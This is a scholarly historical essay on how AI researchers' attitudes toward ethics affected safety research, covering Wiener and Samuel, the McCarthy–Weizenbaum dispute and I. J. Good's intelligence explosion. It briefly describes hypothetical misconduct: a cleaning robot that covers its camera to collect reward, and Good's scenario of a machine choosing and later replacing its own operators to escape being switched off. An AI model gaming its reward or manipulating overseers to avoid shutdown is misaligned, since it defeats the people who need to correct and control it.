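# AI researchers' attitudes toward ethics and their effect on the uptake of safety research

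## What is an attitude toward ethics, and how could it affect safety research?

An attitude toward ethics is a researcher's settled view about whether moral questions belong in artificial intelligence (AI) research and who ought to answer them. Since the field's early decades, people inside and outside it have warned that AI could do harm, and these attitudes underlie researchers' responses. Some researchers took up the warnings as research problems, while others ignored them, resented them or left them to philosophers and lawyers.

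These attitudes may have had practical consequences. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent" machine that would far surpass human intelligence. He wrote that it would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to stay under control. Yet research on keeping AI systems safe took shape as a field only in the mid-2010s, according to a short history in *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui et al., 2026). One explanation for the fifty-year gap is that AI researchers disliked or disregarded moral writing about their work, but there are others, several of which have nothing to do with morals.

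### Ethics, safety, alignment and long-term risk

AI ethics is research and writing on the moral and social effects of AI systems, mostly those already in use. A standard example is ProPublica's 2016 report of racial bias in software that evaluates criminals in the United States.

AI safety research aims to keep current and future AI systems from causing serious unintended harm. For instance, a robot that learns by trial and error has to try new actions without injuring anyone. This problem, called "safe exploration", is one of five listed in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues that gave the field a technical agenda.

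Alignment is the part of AI safety concerned with making a system pursue what its designers or users intend. A cleaning robot that earns a reward whenever it sees no mess could cover its own camera and collect the reward without cleaning up the mess, as its owner wants.

Long-term risk is the possibility that much more capable systems cause catastrophe or escape human control, as Good's machine would if it were not docile. Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone, in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, reserve their own version of the term for harms at least comparable to human extinction in moral significance.

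People in the field use these words differently, and "alignment" is the most disputed. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, observe that safety researchers treat it as a problem of control, whereas ethics researchers ask whose values the system serves. They also found that 83% of collaborations stayed within one of the two groups, in a network of authors drawn from 6,442 conference papers. A researcher's opinion of AI ethics therefore doesn't reliably predict their opinion of AI safety. For example, someone who finds the literature on bias tiresome may spend a career on alignment, or vice versa.

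### Four attitudes that look alike from outside

At least four attitudes toward ethics can lead to a laboratory where nobody works on safety. For example, the researchers might despise moral criticism, or they might worry every day and do nothing about it.

Hostility to moral criticism is the easiest attitude to recognise. The researcher considers moral writing about AI ignorant or obstructive and says so. John McCarthy, who named the field, did this when the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum published a moral critique of AI in 1976. Widder and Nafus (2022) report a milder version in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, for which they interviewed 27 AI engineers. One engineer feared that ethical limits would stop progress across whole industries. Such hostility is weak evidence of a person's own morals, since someone can strongly dislike a moral critic and still refuse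 to build weapons.

Other researchers believe that science and its tools are neutral and that responsibility begins with the user. One engineer in the same interviews compared himself to a maker of pipe-making equipment whose customer uses it to make gun barrels. He said he did not know how he could stop the harm "because I didn't make the gun." Widder and Nafus heard this kind of reasoning most from people who build general-purpose tools, far from any finished product. The reasoning is partly right, because the inventor of a general method cannot foresee every use. But Widder and Nafus object that a better method also makes the harmful uses work better, and that the inventor's contribution to those uses is then overlooked. The developers studied in *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019) also left the main responsibility with their users, even though they were committed to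 preventing harm.

The belief that ethics is someone else's job is different because the researcher who holds it grants that the work raises moral questions. An engineer who built translation demonstrations told Widder and Nafus that the output could always be biased, and that the client who deployed the service bore the final responsibility. Another had no time for such matters, and nobody above him had told him to make any. Burema, Jacobs and Rozborski (2023), in *Elusive technologies, elusive responsibilities*, heard a version of this in focus groups with 21 basic researchers in Germany. Early in a project, the researchers thought it was too soon to know what the work would lead to. After publication, they thought the matter was up to other people. Together, these answers leave no point at which the researcher could have acted. One professor added that if 99 out of 100 scientists hold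 back, it is enough for one to go ahead.

Then there is concern that leads to no action. In a 2025 review of the literature, Ruster, in *Responsible AI Practices*, describes software engineers who could readily name ethical problems in their work but lacked the power to resolve them. Some could not afford to lose the income, some feared for their next job, and some needed the present one to keep a visa. Surveys pick up the concern and miss the rest: a strong majority of the machine learning researchers who answered *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* thought that safety research should have priority, which leaves open whether any of them meant to do it. (Machine learning is the branch of AI in which systems learn from data.)

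The four call for largely different remedies, so it matters which one applies. For example, a better argument might persuade the engineer with the pipe-making machine but would have no effect on the one with the visa.

### Curiosity and benefit

Seth Baum, a researcher at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, has made the most explicit attempt to say what divides AI researchers on these questions. In *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, Baum (2018) distinguishes "intellectualists", who think the reason to develop AI is its intellectual merit, from "societalists", who think the reason is its effect on society. He proposes this division in place of the familiar one between "presentists", who want attention to go to existing and near-term AI, and "futurists", who want it to go to radically transformative AI that may come later.

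Futurists and presentists can each be either intellectualists or societalists. Researchers who want to build a machine with general intelligence because that is the grand dream of their field are futurists and intellectualists. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought long-term risk to a wide public, is a futurist for ethical reasons. Kate Crawford of Microsoft wrote in 2016 that talk of an existential threat distracted from the discrimination already built into AI systems, which makes her a presentist and a societalist. According to Baum, most AI researchers work on near-term systems because they see more intellectual merit in that work, not because of its effects on society.

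As Crawford's case shows, a researcher may dismiss long-term risk for ethical reasons. Roytburg and Miller call this the distraction argument: talent, money and attention are limited, so devoting them to unlikely future catastrophes leaves less for people whom AI systems harm today. They also describe the scoping argument, a complaint from engineers that calls for "justice" or "inclusivity" are often too vague to build into a model. Someone who makes that complaint may still care a good deal about justice.

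Baum based his categories on reading, observation and dealings with both factions. He did not count how many researchers belong to each, and he concedes that the groups overlap, since a researcher can do intellectually ambitious work for society's sake. His account is strongest on how the preference for intellectual merit sustains itself. The US National Science Foundation judges funding proposals on intellectual merit and broader impacts, meaning the work's importance to society. Baum argues that scientists regard intellectual merit as what really counts, and that it is what wins grants and places in top journals.

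*On the promotion of safe and socially beneficial artificial intelligence* (Baum, 2017) divides measures for encouraging beneficial AI work into extrinsic and intrinsic ones. Extrinsic measures impose constraints or incentives, such as a regulation that forbids a certain design, so that researchers do beneficial work even if they do not want to. Intrinsic measures make them want to do it. Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher, was trying to change a norm from within when he urged colleagues to stop "building pure intelligence for its own sake" and to make social benefit part of how they define their job. Baum recommends respected insiders like Russell as messengers.

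Baum's main point is that the first kind of measure depends on the second. Laws that require dog owners to clean up after their dogs work with hardly any enforcement because the owners agree with them. But a constitutional ban on flag burning might lead people to burn more flags in protest. Both examples come from outside AI because there was little research on the field itself. They suggest that researchers who think ethics is none of their business could comply with a rule about it only superficially, or resent it.

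### From attitude to uptake

If attitudes slowed safety research, they did so through several steps. An attitude influences which problems a researcher chooses. The choices of many researchers, some of whom also review papers and hire staff, shape what journals and employers reward. Those rewards in turn affect uptake, which is whether researchers work on, fund, publish or apply safety research, rather than whether they agree that safety matters.

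Each step from attitude to research can fail. A researcher may care about safety but choose another topic because nobody will publish the work; one university researcher told Widder and Nafus that conference audiences do not ask about ethical steps and usually just want to see the result. Incentives can also shape attitudes. An engineer whose employer allots no time to ethics may come to believe that ethics is not an engineer's job, and in that case the attitude is a product of the incentives and explains nothing by itself. People may even stay quiet because of attitudes they wrongly think their colleagues hold. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022) reports that researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language, were split on whether it is unethical to release a system that others can easily misuse, but overestimated how many of their peers would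 say it is not.

Four other explanations compete with this one:

- AGI, or artificial general intelligence, a system that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work, seemed too distant to bother with; the AI researcher Oren Etzioni suggested in 2016 that AI more than 25 years away did not deserve attention.
- No problem seemed workable, because, as the machine learning researcher Andrew Ng put it, "the future is so uncertain".
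- Careers rewarded other work, and the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson recalled that researchers who avoided advanced future AI were afraid to "risk losing our respectability".
- The arguments for long-term risk seemed weak to people who had considered them, which is a judgement about reasoning and implies no contempt for ethics.

In principle, these explanations predict different things. If the obstacle was that advanced AI seemed far off, interest in safety should have risen as AI systems improved, whatever researchers thought of moral philosophy. If researchers lacked workable problems, it should have risen when someone published a list of them. If careers were decisive, it should have followed jobs and grants. If the arguments were weak, better ones should have persuaded people who were unmoved by moral appeals. But much of this happened at once, so timing alone cannot separate the causes. Baum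 notes that the breakthrough in deep learning, the technique behind most recent AI, made dramatic forecasts more plausible in the same few years that Bostrom's book appeared and celebrities began to voice alarm. Amodei's list of problems followed in 2016.

The explanations also overlap. Nilsson's colleagues feared for their respectability, which is a career motive, but their respectability was at risk only because of their peers' attitude toward speculation.

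### What the evidence can show

Archives (old letters, book reviews, reports and memoirs) preserve what people argued before anyone knew how the technology would turn out. But they over-represent famous and quarrelsome people, so a founder's angry review, though good evidence about the founder, is weak evidence about the hundreds of researchers who never wrote one.

Research papers cover far more people, but they report results and seldom motives. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) had a language model score 3,555 papers on AI ethics and AI safety by how much each engages with the other field. They classed 95.4% as disengaged and describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal. The scores can't establish that, because a paper on measuring bias may leave out alignment only because it is outside the paper's topic. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh leave the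 institutions and incentives behind the divide for sociologists and anthropologists to study.

Surveys ask researchers about their attitudes directly, so the results depend on who answers and how the questions are worded. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, invited 99,516 people who had published AI papers and had a response rate of 7.6%. If those who answered care more about social questions than those who didn't, the results suffer from non-response bias, which a large sample does not fix. Wording matters as much. O'Donovan and colleagues asked each researcher for the one thing that worried them most, so they could not count anyone for whom long-term risk came second. They criticize an earlier survey for asking researchers to estimate the probability of human extinction, a question that suggests the worry to the respondent.

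Interviews are the best way to learn people's reasons, but interview studies are small and the people who agree to take part are unusual. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that their 17 interviewees were probably more engaged with the topic than most. Differences in status can also affect what people say. Some of the focus groups that Burema and colleagues ran included both doctoral students and professors, and the interviewers were co-workers of everyone present.

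Conduct is harder to fake than a stated attitude. An employee who gives up a salary over a safety concern is almost certainly sincere, but one who stays may be content, frightened, or objecting in ways that outsiders can't see. One engineer told Widder and Nafus about a client who wanted software to track garment workers. The client's own videos showed these workers on the job from six in the morning until nine at night. Nobody on the engineer's team wanted the project, but no one resigned or signed a letter. Instead, they gave it low priority until the client went away.

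## How did the founders of AI answer moral warnings?

In 1960 Norbert Wiener and Arthur Samuel disagreed in the journal *Science* about whether learning machines were dangerous. Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. Samuel, who worked at IBM, had written a program that learned to play checkers better than he did. Sixteen years later, McCarthy and MIT's Weizenbaum argued by email, along with several colleagues, over Weizenbaum's book and McCarthy's hostile review of it. The surviving messages show which objections they gave up when pressed and which they kept.

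### The purpose put into the machine

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued against the common belief that a machine can produce only what people put into it, and that its makers can therefore always step in and change what it is doing. He granted that people might eventually understand anything a machine did, but a fast machine may finish its task long before they understand it, which makes their criticism useless. He compared them to a driver who reacts too late to keep the car from hitting a wall.

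Wiener's evidence came from checkers. The simplest game-playing programs give fixed numerical weights to features of the board, such as the pieces gained or lost and how freely they can move, and choose the move with the highest total. A learning program also reviews past games from time to time, works out which weights would have best fitted the games it won, and plays on with those. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours, such a program was clearly better than the person who had programmed it. He took this to mean that the program had escaped its maker's "completely effective control", even though the list of features it could consider was still fixed.

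A program that wins at checkers by an unforeseen strategy does no harm, because its programmer wanted it to win. Wiener was worried about machines that could meet their programmed goals without doing what people wanted. A machine that controlled nuclear weapons couldn't learn from real wars, because fighting enough of them would probably wipe out humanity. It would have to learn from war games, and if the rules for winning did not match the country's aims, it might win on points even if the country did not survive. A bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity could bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learned that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener also retold "The Monkey's Paw", W. W. Jacobs's story about a talisman that grants wishes. A man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death, because magic in such tales follows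 the literal wording of a wish.

Wiener concluded from these cases that if people can't interfere with a machine once they have started it, they had better be sure "that the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". This is the alignment problem, and the bottle factory goes wrong in the same way as the cleaning robot that covers its own camera. I. J. Good's 1965 proviso that an ultraintelligent machine be docile is a looser version of the same condition.

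Wiener also wrote that scientists must keep trying to imagine where their work may lead, because each of them sees only a small part of a process that takes generations. They should not assume, he wrote, that the faster they put new powers to use, the better.

### Samuel's reply

Samuel answered in the same journal that September. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces his main argument. He wrote that a machine "is not a genie", has no will and, unless it malfunctions, puts out only what people have put in. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's intentions or "subsidiary intentions derived from these" by rules the programmer specified. Samuel concluded that anyone who thinks otherwise must believe in magic or think human will is an illusion.

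Arthur Samuel's position is a good answer to the fear that machines might come to want power. Wiener had given some cause for that fear by mentioning the novelist Samuel Butler's prediction that machines might take control of mankind, and by comparing an intelligent machine to a clever Greek slave who dominates a less intelligent Roman master. Arthur Samuel's position also has moral merit, because a programmer who accepts it can't blame the program.

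But Wiener's central argument does not depend on machines having a will. The bottle factory ruins its owner by doing exactly what he told it to do, with no intention but his. Samuel comes close to conceding the point when he mentions subsidiary intentions, which are aims that nobody wrote down but that follow from the ones somebody did. The programmer may discover them only when the machine acts on them. A machine's lack of will also does not help an operator who can't react in time. Samuel repeated the slogan that nothing comes out unless somebody puts it in, although Wiener had explained at the outset why it was no ground for confidence.

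Samuel dismissed the danger, but probably not because he thought capable machines were far away. In Samuel (1962), *Artificial Intelligence*, he called AI "neither a myth nor a threat to man" and wrote that some problems which seemed to require human intelligence should by rights go to machines. In 1981, commenting on one of Wiener's early papers, he predicted that computers would soon take over many tasks that people had thought were theirs alone, and he considered this good news. Samuel (1981) wrote that Wiener had developed "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation" and that Wiener's followers were "flaying the computer for man's failings".

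Yet Wiener blamed human failings too. In a later U.S. News & World Report interview, *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, he said that the danger of machines getting the upper hand was real and that it was "essentially intellectual laziness". Samuel approved of Wiener's 1952 remark that the dangers of machines are those of "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings", which is a fair description of the bottle factory. So the two men disagreed less about machines than about whether a human mistake built into a fast machine is a problem for machine builders. Samuel thought it wasn't, much like Widder and Nafus's engineer with the pipe-making machine.

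Samuel was also writing for an anxious public. *Man and Machine in the 1960s* (Hong, 2004) places Wiener's article at the start of a decade of alarm about automation and nuclear war. American manufacturers used seven general-purpose digital machines in 1951 and 7,500 ten years later. So in his 1962 article, Samuel promised that AI would reduce unemployment caused by technology. Someone who treats Wiener's argument as part of that alarm has a reason to reassure people, and perhaps less reason to work on the problem Wiener illustrated with a bottle factory.

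### Weizenbaum's case

In the mid-1960s Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning the user's statements back into questions. He was disturbed that psychiatrists took the program seriously and that users confided in it. His secretary knew that it understood nothing, but when he walked in on her using it, she behaved as if he had interrupted a private conversation. These reactions helped prompt his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), although his concern was older. He had said at a RAND Corporation symposium in 1965 that computer professionals must learn to refuse some work.

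*Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason* (Buchanan, 1976) summarizes Weizenbaum's argument that it is wrong to give computers tasks that call for understanding and empathy. The argument rests on two premises. The first is that it is wrong to cause people to be treated as less than whole persons, and the second is that computers can never fully understand human problems, because some human experience can't be described in a language. Weizenbaum also asked researchers to renounce some projects altogether, including work that amounted to an attack on life itself, work that substituted a machine for human respect and love, and work whose side effects were irreversible and not entirely foreseeable. He called some of this research obscene.

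Joseph Weizenbaum was attacking what he called the "imperialism of instrumental reason", the habit of treating every question as a technical one. The University of St Andrews' teaching notes on his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* give his example from the Vietnam War. Some scientists wanted to stop the carpet bombing but did not think moral opposition was enough, so they proposed a technical alternative, the widespread use of landmines.

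Wiener feared machines that pursue the wrong purpose, whereas Weizenbaum thought that a machine could do its job as intended and still degrade the people who relied on it. Weizenbaum's book belongs more to AI ethics than to AI safety, and a researcher could reject all of it and still share Wiener's fear.

### McCarthy's review

McCarthy ran the AI laboratory at Stanford. In an early draft, dated 17 March 1976, of his review of Weizenbaum's book, McCarthy (1976) complained that Weizenbaum made extreme statements and later contradicted them. He thought the book used computers as another example to support the technology critics Lewis Mumford, Theodore Roszak and Jacques Ellul, who he said considered the scientific view of the world morally wrong. He wrote that Weizenbaum's statements, taken literally, would rule out medicine and experimental biology. A later draft attributed five main points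 to the book. Weizenbaum (1976) disputed nearly all of them on 16 April in *A Response to John McCarthy*, and McCarthy (1976) answered two days later with *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate*.

One of the five was a misreading. McCarthy thought the book denied that computers could reason as powerfully as people. Weizenbaum pointed to the page where he had written that he saw no way to put a limit on a computer's intelligence. He claimed that this intelligence would be alien in some human matters, because a computer would not learn about the world as a person does. McCarthy accepted the correction but disputed the claim, answering that people who can't see, hear or speak still develop views of the world surprisingly like everyone else's. The example is weaker than he supposed, since such people have human bodies and usually grow up in human families.

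Weizenbaum confirmed that a main point of his book was that there are tasks computers should not do, and psychotherapy was the test case. McCarthy saw no objection to a program that cured people. Weizenbaum replied that lobotomy also "cures" certain mental disorders. He feared that patients treated by a machine would come to regard themselves as objects, and that this view of human beings would greatly harm human culture. McCarthy preferred to say that lobotomy does not cure people, because it destroys essential parts of their personalities.

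This point about wording shows where McCarthy and Weizenbaum differed. McCarthy wanted to count every harm as part of the medical result, so that doctors could test for it. When he later proposed questions for a debate, he asked whether it was immoral to attempt a psychiatric program "assuming the precautions customary in medicine". He knew of no existing program that he would support, and he thought the work premature until people understood the mind better. Weizenbaum worried mainly about a culture's idea of what a human being is, which no trial on patients would measure.

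McCarthy was most alarmed by the charge in Weizenbaum's book that some research was obscene. The book had condemned the work of Kenneth Colby, a psychiatrist who wrote programs for therapy. McCarthy argued that if people regarded such work as based on an obscenity, some of them would ask how to prevent it. He asked for a definition of obscenity, and how "a poor AI graduate student" could be sure of avoiding it. He believed that the technology assessment movement, which wanted to examine the effects of new technologies in advance, was trying to get "power of approval over scientific work", and that Weizenbaum was helping it. He called the members of Science for the People, a group of radical scientists, "thugs", and he worried about what might follow if Senator Kennedy read one of the book's remarks about self-serving scientists.

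The request for a definition was fair, because Weizenbaum had not stated his prohibition precisely, and a vague prohibition gives wide discretion to whoever enforces it. But the fear of enforcement does not bear on whether Weizenbaum was right about psychotherapy. He also wanted individuals to refuse work that their own consciences rejected, not a censor to forbid it, and he told McCarthy that nobody needs experts, let alone a priesthood, to decide moral questions for them. After rereading the passage, McCarthy agreed that Weizenbaum did not mean to set himself up as a judge, but he still thought that vague moral language attracts "would-be priests".

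The Defense Department's research agency, ARPA, paid for much of the early work in AI, including a large project on speech recognition. McCarthy accused Weizenbaum of claiming that the department wanted the technology for listening to telephone calls. Weizenbaum denied this. He said he had written that the sponsor saw the project as a step toward an automated battlefield, and that governments would use speech recognition for snooping if they had it. In support, he cited a 1975 *New York Times* report that the National Security Agency was already using computers to sort nearly all the cable and telex messages leaving the country. He thought the department was bad on the whole.

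McCarthy refused to drop his defence of the department unless Weizenbaum dropped the attack. He thought the country had suffered, and would suffer more, because scientists had become estranged from defence. This is a moral judgement about what researchers owe their country, so McCarthy plainly did not think such judgements were out of place in science. His laboratory also had a financial interest, and the letters can't show how far that influenced him.

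**Moral thinking as knowledge.** McCarthy had objected to the claim that science is not the only, or even the main, source of knowledge. Weizenbaum asked how McCarthy knew that his children were his own, and how many of his important decisions had rested on science. McCarthy admitted a misstatement and now held that science is the main reliable source of general knowledge, including knowledge of human behaviour. He added that science is slow, that unguided common sense may sometimes do better, and that he was not satisfied with this version either.

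McCarthy conceded less on moral philosophy. In his review, he wrote that the field had never found a plausible account of how human beliefs relate to the physical world. Weizenbaum retorted that only someone who had mastered the entire literature could say so, and asked whether any authentic model of man could do without moral thinking. He also asked whether McCarthy had a logical calculus that proved Mumford and Ellul wrong, a jab at McCarthy's ambition to formalize the world. *Idle Worship*, Spectrum Computing's review of the book, quotes McCarthy as saying that only the lack of "a sufficiently powerful logical calculus" had kept researchers from formalizing every aspect of it. McCarthy replied to Weizenbaum that if anybody had found a plausible model, he would probably have seen it mentioned in the admittedly few sources he had read. He allowed some chance that a correct model existed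 but had not become prominent.

McCarthy also conceded that he would have to drop or rewrite a line tying the book to the "new left", which Weizenbaum had likened to calling people "commies", and that he should rephrase a remark linking the book to academic politics at MIT. He then proposed an oral debate at MIT because, he said, people exchanging polemics dwell on verbal slips. The debate would leave out the Defense Department, academic politics and the sources of either man's opinions, and cover questions such as whether "obscenity" can apply to research and whether ARPA's speech project was immoral. But in September Weizenbaum (1976) wrote to Buchanan that McCarthy seemed disinclined to modify his review or, as Weizenbaum put it, to correct it.

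Many of McCarthy's complaints were about the book's manners and accuracy, and did not depend on its moral argument. He thought it unjust, for instance, that Weizenbaum repeated the linguist Noam Chomsky's dismissal of computer linguists as hackers while praising much of their work elsewhere. He also distrusted moral verdicts that had no clear definition and that somebody might enforce. He did not object to moral questions as such, and wrote that "what should I do" and "what may I do" were more fruitful than asking who one is. In practice, Weizenbaum left the decision to the individual researcher's conscience, which he trusted, and McCarthy also left it to the researcher because he distrusted committees.

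### Kuipers, Buchanan and Lederberg

Other scientists who disliked the book's tone agreed with more of it. Benjamin Kuipers of MIT's AI laboratory told McCarthy that his review was well done and to the point. He then sent a list of the good points that Weizenbaum had made, often poorly, in what *Some thoughts on Joe Weizenbaum's book* (Kuipers, 1976) calls "harsh and sometimes shrill accusations". One was that scientific description can't by itself tell anyone what to do, because prescriptions rest on values, and that people who think values trivial tend to miss this. Another was that a person must be responsible for everything a machine does.

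Kuipers reached nearly the same conclusion as Weizenbaum about psychotherapy, but for a different reason. He argued that an enormous cultural gulf would separate an intelligent computer from people, and that social scientists know how much common culture a psychiatrist or a judge needs to share with a client. He therefore considered a computer unsuitable for either job, but "as a technical judgment, rather than as a moral judgment". AI researchers could accept this version of the restriction more easily because it did not require them to judge anyone's conduct. It was also provisional, since engineers might one day remove a technical obstacle. Kuipers also differed from Samuel in remarking that responsibility for computers was hard to settle because they have a much greater capacity for "independent and unanticipated action" than other machines.

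Buchanan, a computer scientist at Stanford, objected to the moral argument itself. He observed that it is sometimes right to treat people as anonymous, as in voting, so the rule about treating people as whole persons is hard to apply. He also thought Weizenbaum's guidelines would forbid too much, because almost any interesting research on energy, communication or transport could have unforeseen effects. The appeal to conscience did not reassure him either. He wrote that we don't know what another person's conscience tells him, so we are not necessarily safer because he has consulted it.

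Buchanan most disliked a passage in which Weizenbaum asked why anyone should have to explain a decision to stop dangerous research. He argued that the public and its representatives can't make informed decisions if scientists give no reasons for theirs. He wanted more moral argument than Weizenbaum offered, and he concluded that the book raised questions "that all scientists need to answer for themselves".

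Buchanan preferred Wiener's approach of dividing the work sensibly between people and computers. He drew research problems from it, such as how a program can give a manager enough information to accept responsibility for its output, and how it can convey its own scope and limitations. He thought a program less dangerous if it could show its reasoning and answer questions about its assumptions, and if its users were able and willing to overrule it. At least one prominent researcher in 1976 could therefore turn a moral warning into technical work. This is only partial evidence against the explanation that safety had no workable problems to offer, because Buchanan's questions concerned programs that advise people and did not cover machines that act too fast for anyone to consult them.

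The geneticist Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel laureate at Stanford, reviewed Weizenbaum's book for the *New York Times*, which accepted the piece but, as far as he knew, never printed it. In *Weizenbaum book*, a version he sent to McCarthy in March, Lederberg (1976) found both "well-reasoned analysis and passionate pleading". He regretted the personal attacks, which relied on quotations from twenty years before, and he accused Weizenbaum of obscurantism about the brain. He recalled that biologists had once lost time because some of them held that chemistry could never explain how cells reproduce. He was also less confident than Weizenbaum about deciding which inventions were dangerous. Speech recognition might make mass wiretapping irresistible, but it might also free millions of office workers from transcribing other people's words.

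Lederberg did accept that human understanding depends on a lifetime of being human and of having "shared love", and that some decisions should therefore stay with people. He also argued, in a point that bears on Samuel's old argument, that designers' belief that they planned well is no reason to trust programs that grow more complex by their own dynamics. Each such program becomes an experiment that only experience can validate. He later added a passage on computer therapy to his *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, asking whether ELIZA's users were really confused or found some use in talking to themselves, and whether anyone could show that the method helped. He was sceptical, but would not treat his scepticism as conclusive.

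Lederberg (1976), in *Weizenbaum book reviews*, said he had altered one sentence after Weizenbaum privately pointed out an unintended reading. He probably meant the sentence in the March version that said those who deify machines "deserve the human sacrifices" that may result when people neglect their moral responsibility. Weizenbaum had come to America as a Jewish refugee from Nazi Germany. The revised sentence warns instead that giving up this responsibility could "once again ignite the holocaust", and it makes Weizenbaum's moral point more strongly than the original did.

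Stanford's AI laboratory issued three reviews of Weizenbaum's book together in November 1976, by Buchanan, Lederberg and McCarthy. McCarthy's review angered Weizenbaum, who wrote a five-page reply. Weizenbaum had told Buchanan that he did not feel "compelled by anger" to respond to Buchanan's review, because it was not offensive. He thought it was deep enough to deserve a careful reply, but feared he would not find the time to write one. As a result, the most thorough criticism of his moral argument went unanswered.

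### Weizenbaum's reputation

Weizenbaum kept his post at MIT, but the quarrel lasted for years. After he reviewed a book by the AI researcher Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck in 1983, the two sent a mocking letter to the *New York Review of Books*, saying they were trying not to let it go to their heads that he had compared them with Goebbels and Stalin. Weizenbaum replied that the letter offended his sense of genuine human discourse. In a further exchange, McCarthy began *Reply to Weizenbaum* (1986) by correcting a spelling, then referred readers to his old review and offered copies on request.

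Weizenbaum's manner accounts for some of the hostility. Kuipers, Buchanan and Lederberg all took the moral questions seriously in their reviews, but all complained about his attacks on colleagues. The reviews therefore don't show that the field punished him simply for raising ethics.

The historian Zachary Loeb, who studied Weizenbaum's correspondence with Mumford, places him in a "community of criticism" rather than portraying him as a lone prophet, as is usual, though Loeb adds that Weizenbaum found the role lonely. Mumford had read the whole manuscript and persuaded him that it sometimes matters when a member of the scientific establishment repeats what humanists have long been saying. Most of the allies Weizenbaum named, such as Mumford, Ellul and Hannah Arendt, worked outside computing, so they could give him arguments and company but could not hire AI researchers or referee their papers.

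Weizenbaum also had quiet sympathisers inside the field. In 1974 he wrote to Mumford that graduate students in AI had read the manuscript and agreed that its questions belonged on the agenda. In March 1976 he reported that many colleagues had thanked him for the book and said that they shared his concerns but had never voiced them in public. Their silence may have made the field look more hostile to moral criticism than it was, much as language researchers in the 2022 survey overestimated their peers' indifference to misuse. Weizenbaum was not a neutral witness to his own support, but his word is not the only evidence of it. Kuipers, who worked in MIT's AI laboratory, sent his list of the book's good points to its harshest reviewer.

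## Why was long-term risk left off the research agenda before 2015?

Between Wiener's warning and Weizenbaum's, the British statistician I. J. Good argued that machines might one day redesign themselves until people could no longer keep up. Good, an eminent academic who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, asked more than once for a serious study of the problem. Hardly any AI researchers studied it over the next four decades. A panel from their professional association examined the idea in 2008 and 2009 and was sceptical. Yet by January 2015, several of its members had signed an open letter calling for safety research.

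### Good's argument

Good (1965) began *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* with the claim that human survival depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine, one that would surpass people at every intellectual activity, including designing machines. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers explained what would follow if people built one. Because the machine would be a better designer than they are, it could design a machine better than any they could build, and therefore better than itself. Its successor could do the same. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

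The argument does not specify how long each redesign would take or how much it would improve the machine. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, which did not happen, and he expected it to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry". He also had to answer skeptics such as B. V. Bowden, who had argued that a machine with merely human intelligence would be pointless. Good thought this overlooked what such a machine would lead to.

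Good expressed more worry in his other writings than in the 1965 paper. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early arguments about catastrophe, quotes him as writing in 1959 that the explosion might end in utopia or in "the extermination of the human race", and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving people. In 1970 he explained why an off switch might not be enough. The machine could recommend its own operators, choose older men who did not fear for their jobs, suggest that they be well paid, and later replace them with robots. He concluded that people would have to watch the machine's "motivation", as they do with politicians'. He called for an association to consider the subject and hoped for a thorough discussion of safeguards by 1980.

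Few researchers responded to Good's argument. He had remarked in 1965 that it was curious how seldom anyone made his point outside science fiction. Muehlhauser's timeline, which records only new arguments and not all of those, has seven entries from 1966 to 1993. Two are Good's own, two draw on novels, and one comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec. Moravec granted in 1988 that intelligent machines threaten human existence, but he wanted to build them anyway because a more capable civilization would stand a better chance against viruses and asteroids. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) also list the AI pioneers Marvin Minsky, Ray Solomonoff and Nils Nilsson among those who discussed the question, though Minsky did so in the afterword to a science fiction story.

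### The argument in 2010

Chalmers wanted to bring the idea to academic philosophers and scientists. He noted that people had discussed it mostly on internet forums, in popular books and at workshops run by the independent Singularity Institute, and he suspected that its speculative flavour had put academics off. He therefore broke it into premises, so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say where it went wrong:

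- There will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human (he calls this simply "AI").
- If there is AI, there will be AI+, which is more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
- If there is AI+, there will be AI++, which is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse.

Chalmers allowed centuries for human-level AI and decades for each later stage, unless a disaster or a decision to stop prevented them. He wrote that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, although he put the chance of it before 2100 at more than half. So even a philosopher who took an intelligence explosion seriously agreed with the sceptics that it was probably not close.

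Drew McDermott, an AI researcher at Yale, objected to the move from AI+ to AI++ because a series of improvements can continue forever without getting very far. If the first improvement adds one unit of intelligence and each later one adds half as much as the one before, the total gain never reaches two units. Chalmers, in *The Singularity: A Reply*, answered that he had defined each generation as more intelligent than the last by at least some fixed amount, δ. Gains of that kind do add up without limit, so McDermott's formal point fails, but someone must still show that a machine can always find another improvement of that size.

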